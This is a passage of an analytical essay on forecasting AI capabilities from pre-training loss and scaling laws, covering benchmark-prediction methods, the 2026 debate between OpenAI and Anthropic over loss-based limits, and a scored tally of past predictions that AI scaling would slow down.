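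Some jumps in test scores also remain when the scoring rule is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss had about the same test scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, scores rose above chance only once the loss fell below about 2.2, and a smoother scoring rule didn't remove this threshold. So with a fixed training recipe, loss is a good guide to capability, and a task can become possible at a real loss threshold. But the researchers identified the threshold only after testing models on both sides of it.

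### What multiple-choice scoring does to a forecast

A year after the paper on mirages, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) asked why task scores were still hard to predict if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly with scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* they traced how the scores of five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks were calculated, stage by stage.

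Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write. This number tracks compute closely. The scorer converts it to a probability, divides that by the total probability of all the listed options, and marks the answer right if the correct option has the largest share. The relationship with compute gets weaker at each step.

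Suppose a small model gives the correct option on a question a probability of 2%, a tempting wrong option 1%, and the two other wrong options 0.5% each, so it picks the correct one. A larger model gives the correct option 6% and the tempting wrong option 8%. The correct option is now three times as probable, an improvement of 1.1 nats, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

Accuracy therefore depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers as well as the right one. A scaling law for the correct answer doesn't predict the probabilities of the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers could fit scaling laws to the wrong options too, which would make accuracy harder to predict, but not impossible.

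### Methods for predicting task scores

The most common method has two steps. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first uses a formula like Chinchilla's to predict a model's task loss, which is its loss on the correct answers to one benchmark. It then converts the task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta used almost the same procedure for Llama 3.

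The ladder of small models had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths of time. One target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the targets took about 80 and 190 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the targets. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both targets were within 2 percentage points. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Those were often tasks where the score varied widely from one checkpoint of a training run to the next.

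The S-shaped curve is the fragile part. A common version is

accuracy = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, and s controls how steep the rise is. The table compares two such curves for a test with four options. Curve A has s = 20 and L₀ = 1.0, and curve B has s = 12.4 and L₀ = 0.929. All of these numbers are invented.

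| Task loss | Accuracy, curve A | Accuracy, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (small model) | 26% | 27% |
| 1.1 (small model) | 34% | 33% |
| 1.0 (target) | 62% | 47% |
| 0.9 (larger target) | 91% | 69% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 30% by about 1.5 points. The forecaster therefore can't determine from the two small models which curve is right, even though the curves differ by 22 points at a loss of 0.9. Estimating the floor of a scaling law presents the same difficulty, but choosing wrongly matters more here. Two fits of Chinchilla's formula gave losses a few percent apart, whereas one of these curves predicts a mediocre score and the other a nearly perfect one.

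Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues skipped the middle step because errors in the two steps can compound. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), they fitted accuracy directly to compute while holding the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Their formula, −log(accuracy) = A · C^(−α), closely resembles the one OpenAI had used for pass rates. They tested it on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The mean error was under 3 points on runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The direct formula also extrapolated better than the two-step procedure.

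If a model starts at 40% accuracy and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks −log(accuracy) by 30%, a rate chosen only for illustration, three such increases raise its accuracy to 53%, 64% and then 73%. As compute grows, the formula approaches 100%, which no model can reach on a benchmark with mislabelled questions. Extrapolating with the formula is probably safe over a factor of 6.7 in compute and much less so over a factor of a thousand.

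Forecasters who can't train their own series of increasingly large models can use models that other people have trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models. A few underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation in scores, and within a model family these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues used S-shaped curves to relate these dimensions to performance, and could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler tests.

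That last result helps forecasters guess how a model will do on an expensive test once they have its scores on cheaper ones. It helps less with a model that doesn't exist yet, because they have to guess how efficient its model family will be. The smaller models in an established family show this, but for a new training recipe, smaller models may not exist or may be secret.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), by Hu, Pan and colleagues, replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on checkpoints of open models to predict how accuracy will develop over the rest of a training run. Its inputs are the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens, rather than their average. Across 66 tasks its mean error was 2.04 points, compared with 3.29 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from average loss. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training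 data. But it needs data from the early part of the run it is predicting, so it is more useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run than to an outsider forecasting a model for 2028.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | How far it reached | Reported mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps (Bhagia and colleagues) | 16 small models | About 80 to 190 times the compute | Within 2 points on four tasks, 6.9 on four others |
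| Direct formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | Small models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Under 3 points |
| Trained network (Hu, Pan and colleagues) | The early part of the same run | The rest of the run | 2.04 points on 66 tasks |

### Predictable scaling in 39% of cases

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) seems to conflict with these methods. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data on 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up mattered a great deal. Measuring the loss on a different text could even reverse which of two training corpora looked better for the task.

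The papers define success differently, which explains much of the contrast. Rival groups with different standards of care don't explain it, because Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Suppose every model in a series scores about 25% on a four-option test because all of them are guessing. A forecast of 25% for a slightly larger model will probably be right to within a point or two, which is an excellent result when measured by average error. Lourie and colleagues would count the same task as having no predictable trend. An average error of 2 or 3 points is therefore compatible with most tasks scaling unpredictably, particularly when the forecast covers a short range and few scores change much within it.

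The choice of tasks matters too. Bhagia and colleagues got good results on half of their eight tasks, which is not far from 39%. OpenAI fitted its formula only to problems that small models could sometimes solve. Performance is easy to predict on a benchmark where small models score well above chance and large models still score far below the maximum. Researchers developing a method have good reason to start with such benchmarks.

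Averaging over tasks also makes capability easier to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) collected much of the data that Lourie and colleagues reanalysed. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, they reported successfully predicting the average error rate over a set of tasks from experiments with a twentieth of the compute. Scores on individual tasks can jump at different points while the average over many tasks changes smoothly. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across about 30 public models from different developers. The average benchmark score in an area correlated at about −0.95 with the loss on text from the same area.

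Forecasters can therefore justify a much narrower range for an average over many benchmarks than for a single one. For a single task on which current models score near zero, none of these methods gives much reason for confidence in a predicted date.

### OpenAI's loss levels

The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 is about the same step, but for models far larger than those in most of these experiments. In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Jakub Pachocki ties new abilities to particular losses on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, which began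 to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results.

He also writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, said more bluntly in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. Pachocki's levels therefore describe the past. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't say which ones, so this prediction would be hard to score.

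The mathematics result is the best evidence for a link between lower loss and capability, because OpenAI had been trying similar problems on weaker models for so long. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* accepts Pachocki's account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the jump, since everything about these models improves over time. The cause is uncertain because a newer model usually has better post-training as well as a lower loss.

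The history of reasoning models supports one part of Pachocki's view but shows why it is hard to use to predict when capabilities will arrive. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its first reasoning models, trained to produce long chains of thought, in September 2024. The o1 model had a base loss of 0.904, almost the same as GPT-4's. The latent ability had apparently existed for a year and a half before OpenAI learned how to bring it out. A forecaster in 2023 who predicted loss perfectly would have expected almost no improvement over that period.

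A comparison with another developer could separate the effect of loss from that of OpenAI's particular recipes. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer, and placed it near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss largely determines latent ability, similar post-training should give MAI-2 similar capabilities. A large gap between the two finished models would suggest that training data or post-training matters more than Pachocki's levels imply.

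### Equal losses and unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objects to basing a limit on it, partly because loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

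His main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, using the values that best fit all the scores together. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The two sets are close where they can be checked, though. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and Anthropic scores them at 142.5 and 149.

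机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, reports Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models also differ in score, though by less, despite having almost identical losses.

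This is strong evidence that loss alone doesn't determine capability, but no evidence that lower loss has stopped helping. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairer comparison because neither had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3. Between those two models, a fall of 0.028 in loss went with a gain of 10 points. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, written the day after GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, gives the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as 69%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 31% for the original GPT-4. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that GPT-4.5 achieved the benchmark results the company had expected. Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, concluded from o1's lead over GPT-4.5 that pre-training was not the best use of compute in 2025, but that it wasn't dead.

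OpenAI hasn't published a score for GPT-4.5 with o3's post-training. If the gains from better pre-training and from post-training were additive, that model would have scored about 159, far above either GPT-4.5 or o3. The combined gain might be larger than the sum, since a better base model gives reinforcement learning more skills to build on, or smaller, since pre-training and post-training may teach some of the same skills. Without a score for such a model, we can't tell from Kaplan's figures how much a lower loss improves a reasoning model.

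Anthropic's models from 2026 come closer to an answer. These are the losses and index scores that 机器之心 reports for seven of them, measured on Anthropic's own text and in its own units:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
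| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower loss score higher, except for the August model, which scores lower than its loss would suggest. A straight line fitted to the seven data points rises by 5.6 index points for each 0.01 fall in loss and misses the actual scores by 1.4 index points on average. Someone who knew in December 2026 what loss Anthropic's next model would have could probably estimate its score fairly well.

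The same line predicts scores that are too high for older models. At 0.279, the reported loss of all three Sonnet models, it predicts about 155, which is 15 to 25 points above their scores. Post-training improved a lot between those models and the ones in the fit, and the line wrongly includes that improvement in the effect of loss. So it can only be used for models close in time to those in the fit, and only while post-training keeps improving at about the same pace relative to loss.

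OpenAI's models provide similar evidence. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Growth in the ECI has not sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. A given fall in loss must therefore bring fewer index points than it used to, at least for OpenAI. That is a reason to be careful with Pachocki's idea that smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor. It doesn't refute him, because the index may not measure the abilities he has in mind, and equal gains on the index need not mean equal gains in anything a user would notice.

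*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. That is a sensible reading of the figures, assuming competent post-training. A forecaster can use predicted loss to estimate how good a model will be with roughly today's post-training, but then has to add something for improvements in reinforcement learning, which no scaling law for loss covers. The frontier of Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, which suggests how large that addition has been. The gap isn't a clean measure of what reasoning training contributes, because companies also moved their effort away from models without reasoning.

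Developers could also change the relation on purpose. Kaplan warns that if a binding limit were placed on loss, developers could easily make it look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Doing so need not hurt sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A conversion from loss to capability fitted to the models of 2026 would then give scores that are too low, even if every published loss were accurate.

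## How predictions of a slowdown have turned out

The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* repeats a common claim about scaling: "Every time people predicted slowdowns, they were wrong." If that were true, it would be a good reason to bet against the next such prediction. To check it, a forecaster has to list the predictions and decide what would have made each one right.

### Rules for scoring

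Each entry should start from a dated statement in the speaker's own words, since later retellings drift from the original. The date also needs checking, because it determines which later models can test the claim. For example, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, places a remark about scaling by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in December 2024, but New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024) had already quoted it on 23 November. The few weeks' difference doesn't matter here, because Nadella's remark doesn't belong on the list. He said that scaling laws were empirical observations and that some scepticism was healthy, which isn't a forecast.

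The next step is to decide what the claim is about. It may concern the scaling law, the trajectory, the value of scaling or the arrival of human-level AI. Public figures rarely mention loss, so "trajectory" here also covers how capable the best models are over time. Each type needs its own test:

| What the claim is about | What would make a predicted slowdown come true |
|---|---|
| The law | A larger run with the same recipe has a clearly higher loss than the fitted curve predicts |
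| The trajectory | The best models stop improving, or improve much more slowly, for at least a year |
| The value of scaling | A larger pre-training run improves a model less than earlier ones did, with post-training held equal |
| Human-level AI | It has not arrived by a stated date, under a stated definition |

Each claim then gets one of four verdicts: it failed, came true, came true in part or cannot be scored. Each claim gets the strongest reading its words allow, but not one that the speaker adopted only afterwards. A claim hedged with "may" is still scored, but if it fails, it should count less against the speaker than an unhedged claim would.

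### Marcus in 2022 and Gates in 2023

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and long-standing critic of deep learning, made the best-known prediction of a slowdown in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). "We may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning," he wrote, citing research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on measures including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

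The obvious test of this claim is GPT-4, which came out a year later and was trained with about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. It got nearly every question right on Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning task on which OpenAI's larger models had previously done worse than its smaller ones. GPT-4 also had better data and post-training than GPT-3, so scale doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the claim failed, because a limit that was already holding models back in early 2022 should have shown up in GPT-4.

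Another claim in Marcus's essay has held up better. He argued that predicting words better is not the same as comprehension, and that larger models were becoming more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. By Elon Musk's account, xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times the compute of its predecessor, yet when Marcus tried it in February 2025, it produced a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. If the claim is that scaling alone would not stop models from making things up, it held for at least the next three years. The success is narrow, because he didn't say how rare such errors would have to become to prove him wrong, and they could have become much rarer without disappearing.

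When Marcus later graded his own essay, he conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work, but he called the essay "bang on" in most other respects. That assessment is too generous to the essay's claim that limits were already near.

Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI disagreed and that he could be wrong. He still expected AI software to become more accurate and much cheaper within two to five years, according to Handelsblatt as quoted by BizPac Review (2023).

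Gates was nearly right about OpenAI's pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the exception. But he was wrong about the finished models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o3, which came out before GPT-5, scored 22 points above GPT-4o, which was already better than the original GPT-4.

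A stricter test of Gates's prediction would be whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-2, a jump that The Decoder reports he called "incredible". This is hard to tell because no single test covers all three models. OpenAI notes that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and that most modern ones would make little sense for GPT-2.

### The claims of November 2024

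In early November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and press reports soon described the next generation of models as disappointing. Andreessen's claim about the trajectory of capabilities quickly proved wrong. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months earlier, and according to IT之家, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored about 7 points above their predecessors on Anthropic's index.

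In the same month, Marcus declared in *CONFIRMED* that large language models had "indeed reached a point of diminishing returns". On the weakest reading, this is trivially true, because returns under a power law diminish from the first run onwards. A more interesting reading is that the next big pre-training run would bring smaller gains than companies had come to expect.

GPT-4.5 came out three months later and gives some support to that reading. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* puts its compute at nearly ten times that of GPT-4 and describes it as widely seen as underwhelming. Yet it scored well above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. A commenter on the post argues that the recent models people compared with GPT-4.5 had plausibly used about a third of its compute, so users were seeing the effect of only a threefold increase. The commenter expected the training systems of 2028 to 2030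 to allow another 120 to 250 times as much compute, and did not find a threefold increase convincing evidence of what that would achieve.

Then, in 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply, and they began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI credits both research and compute, so these results don't show what more compute alone would have done, but they do show that pre-training was not exhausted. Marcus was right that a larger base model would compare poorly with a reasoning model in early 2025, but wrong if he meant that the returns would stay low.

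### Sutskever's two statements

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has more standing than most sceptics because he did so much to make scaling popular. In December 2024 he told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pre-training "as we know it" would end, since there is only one internet to train on. His prediction cannot be scored, because he gave no date and "as we know it" is hard to test. A developer who trains on rewritten web pages, for example, has arguably stopped doing pre-training as people knew it in 2024.

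In a November 2025 interview, quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, after which "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This is best read as a claim that new ideas would now be more valuable than further scaling.

Sutskever's claim came true in part. The evidence from 2026 fits it fairly well, since METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But a good deal of the research went into pre-training language models, and Transformer counts Sutskever among those who think scaling them is a dead end. The claim would be easier to judge if he had said how much of the progress had to come from research.

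### Claims about human-level AI

Before leaving Meta in 2025, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." Three years earlier, LeCun had mocked Marcus's essay and written that AI was not hitting a wall. The two positions are compatible because LeCun expects progress from other designs. According to Transformer, his alternative is a system that predicts a compressed, abstract description of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, and learns by acting as well as watching.

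LeCun's claim that scaling alone won't produce human-level AI may well be correct, but it cannot be scored. Neither a falling loss nor a high benchmark score refutes it. To refute it, someone would have to build human-level AI by enlarging an otherwise unchanged language model, and no leading company is trying to do that. The leading companies all add reinforcement learning and other methods, so LeCun could grant that a future system is human-level and still say that scaling alone hadn't produced it.

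The same goes for the broadest version of Marcus's view. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus wrote in 2026 that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A claim that something will never happen can be proven wrong, but no particular date can confirm it. An enthusiast who expected AGI in 2030 would also have said in 2026 that scaling hadn't led to it.

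Marcus's 2022 essay made a near-term claim about scaling limits, which failed. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That was one of its themes, but this description leaves out the failed claim.

### Claims too recent to score

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report every five years, and the third came out on 10 November 2026. The first of its 12 takeaways, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier towards reasoning. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel expects progress to come more from better algorithms, longer reasoning and models of modest size.

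This prediction is too new to score as a forecast. It is doubtful as a description of 2026, since OpenAI's figures from the same month show pre-training loss falling faster than before, and METR saw no sign that data would soon be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic. It describes 2024 and 2025 much better. The panel warned that its report, which covers a five-year period, would be out of date by the time anyone read it. A reasonable test would be whether the best models of late 2028 use less pre-training compute than the best of 2026.

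The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who sat on the panel, had argued in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size was becoming a less dependable source of progress. The tally includes only the panel's report, because counting both would come close to counting one opinion twice and because the essay gives no date for its prediction.

Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, published a report that seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that "AI capability is not plateauing" and is accelerating. One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, on which scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Some of that rise may be memorisation, since public test problems can end up in training data. Still, the two reports can both be right, because AI Index describes how capability is changing and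 AI100 describes one way of raising it.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 after eight months, thinks that language models generalise poorly and that more scale won't fix this. He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho is starting a business that sells such data, so he has an interest in the forecast, but he does at least give an amount. The same article says Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, thinks recent models are becoming more specialised, improving at code and mathematics while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Hunt is only about 40% confident in this, but giving a probability makes his view more useful than most of the statements above, because forecasters can score a probability even when the event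 doesn't happen.

### The tally

| Claim | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning may already be running into scaling limits | Value of scaling | Failed |
| Marcus, March 2022: larger models are not more trustworthy | Value of scaling | Came true, on a narrow reading |
| Gates, October 2023: GPT technology has reached a plateau | Trajectory | Came true in part |
| Andreessen, November 2024: models are hitting the same ceiling | Trajectory | Failed |
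| Marcus, November 2024: returns are now diminishing | Value of scaling | Came true in part |
| Sutskever, December 2024: pre-training as we know it will end | Trajectory | Cannot be scored |
| LeCun, 2025: scaling language models won't reach human-level AI | Human-level AI | Cannot be scored |
| Sutskever, November 2025: back to the age of research | Value of scaling | Came true in part |
| Marcus, 2026: scaling would not lead to AGI | Human-level AI | Cannot be scored |
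| Ho, 2026: scaling alone won't fix poor generalisation | Value of scaling | Cannot be scored yet |
| AI100, November 2026: scaling is running into constraints | Trajectory | Cannot be scored yet |

By type, the eleven claims come out as follows:

| About | Failed | Came true in part | Came true | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The trajectory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
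| The value of scaling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-level AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Not every predicted slowdown was wrong. Of the six claims that can be scored, two failed outright. But both of the scorable claims about the trajectory were wrong about how capable the best models would become, which is what most people want to know.

Nobody on the list made a definite claim about the scaling law. Marcus and Nadella said that scaling laws might not hold forever, which is true of any fitted curve. Kaplan and colleagues were more specific in 2020, roughly estimating the compute at which their own fitted laws would conflict, but they gave no date. Public arguments about whether "scaling laws have hit a wall" are almost always about something other than whether pre-training loss still follows the fitted curve.

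### What distorts the tally

Vague wording has the largest effect on the score. Each of the three claims that came partly true failed on one reading and succeeded on another. A hostile judge could count five of the six scorable claims as wrong, and a friendly judge could count four of the six as right, even if they agreed on the facts.

Four of the eleven entries are from Marcus, as are three of the six that can be scored. He has made similar claims at other times. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), for example, he considered what might follow "if we are approaching a plateau". Listing every restatement would make the sceptics' record look longer without adding much information. Marcus's November 2024 claim isn't clearly independent of Andreessen's either, since Marcus later cited Andreessen's remark as one of the first signs that scaling might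 be hitting a wall.

The list also favors famous claims. Marcus's 2022 essay is easy to find partly because Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Musk and LeCun all ridiculed it. Lohn and Musser's 2022 report, which correctly expected growth in training compute to slow, caused no comparable dispute, and people who say slowdown predictions always fail seldom mention it. A fair base rate would need a sample chosen before anyone knew the results, such as every forecast published in a given journal or newspaper in one year. These eleven claims illustrate the kinds of mistakes people make but don't give a reliable failure rate.

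### What the enthusiasts got wrong

Enthusiasts have also been wrong, often in predictions with clearer deadlines. In 2024 Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". That prediction failed on any ordinary reading. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that a leading model reads analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Six years later, according to Nautilus, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

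Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more accurate prediction. In an essay that Marcus discusses in Nautilus, Altman wrote that computers would be able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Chatbots now routinely read documents and give advice, though people still argue about whether they think.

A less obvious mistake was to equate gains from larger models with gains in general. Altman and others at OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be significantly better than GPT-4, and it was. But Epoch AI estimates that it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, so the improvement came mostly from something other than more pre-training compute. The fall in loss that people had expected from the next big base model didn't come until 2026. Someone who used a scaling law in 2023 to predict a much better base model by 2025 would have been too early, even though the law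 hadn't failed.

The slogan "scale is all you need" is harder to judge. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus quotes this as an expression of faith in size alone, but de Freitas also listed making models safer and more efficient among the remaining work. He set no date, so his claim, like LeCun's, can't be scored.

Some enthusiasts also misread the evidence. In April 2024 Marcus criticised Ethan Mollick, a business professor, for writing that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus was right, because the study behind the figure measured how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling, and halving that compute doesn't make a model twice as capable.

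More recently, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete by itself with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October 2026 than the scenario *AI 2027* implied. Naam suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade. Four months is a short period, but if he is right, a forecaster could be correct about benchmark scores and still expect too much from AI at work.

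Nearly all of these quotations from enthusiasts come from articles by Marcus, who picked them because they looked foolish. The sample is at least as skewed as the list of failed slowdown predictions, so comparing the two failure rates is pointless.

### Whether a change of method refutes a predicted slowdown

Several of these verdicts are open to dispute because reasoning models raised capability with almost no change in pre-training loss. An enthusiast would say the slowdown never came, while a sceptic would say it did and OpenAI had to find another way to make progress. Which of them is right depends on what the original prediction said would slow down.

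A new training recipe has its own scaling curve, so its success does not show whether loss under the old recipe would have kept following the old curve. Only a larger run with the old recipe can show that, and a company that has found a better recipe has no reason to pay for one.

A forecast that progress in capability will slow fails if a new method keeps that progress going. Andreessen said that models were reaching a ceiling, and they went past it, so his claim failed even though much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. He could have avoided this by adding a condition, such as "unless someone finds another way to use the compute", but the forecast would then have been weaker and less interesting. If a forecast is only about loss, a better pre-training recipe counts against it, but better post-training doesn't.

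A model that improved without a better base does not refute a 2023 prediction that larger base models would bring smaller gains. The switch to reasoning training is only weak evidence for that prediction, however, because a company will move its chips to reasoning training if that offers a large gain for a modest cost, even if pre-training improves models as much as it ever did.

Whether Marcus was right depends on how scaling is defined. In November 2024 he described it as adding data and compute without fundamental changes to the architecture. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's reasoning models kept the same basic architecture and used more compute for training and for answering. By that definition, their gains came from scaling and count against him. Three months later he described extra time for reasoning as "a new thing to try to scale" and reserved "pure scaling" for pre-training. Either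 definition is defensible, so a forecaster needs to choose one before the results come in.

The evidence that would refute a prediction about human-level AI depends on whether the prediction is about a date or a method. A prediction that human-level AI won't arrive before 2035 fails if it arrives earlier by any method. LeCun's prediction that scaling alone won't produce it would still hold if the system that succeeded relied on one of the designs he favours.

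The same standard has to apply to optimistic forecasts. Reasoning models support the prediction that AI would keep improving, but not the prediction that larger models would be enough. Another commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* makes this point about the forecasts of 2020. Models became much better, but they also needed improvements in post-training that the scaling argument hadn't predicted.

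A correct prediction about one method can therefore mislead about the overall outcome. Marcus and Nadella both compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Marcus wrote that Moore's law had arguably begun to slow about a decade before his 2022 essay. Yet the compute used to train leading models grew much faster than transistor counts, because companies bought many more chips and designed them for training. A forecast of training compute based on transistor counts alone would have been far too low.

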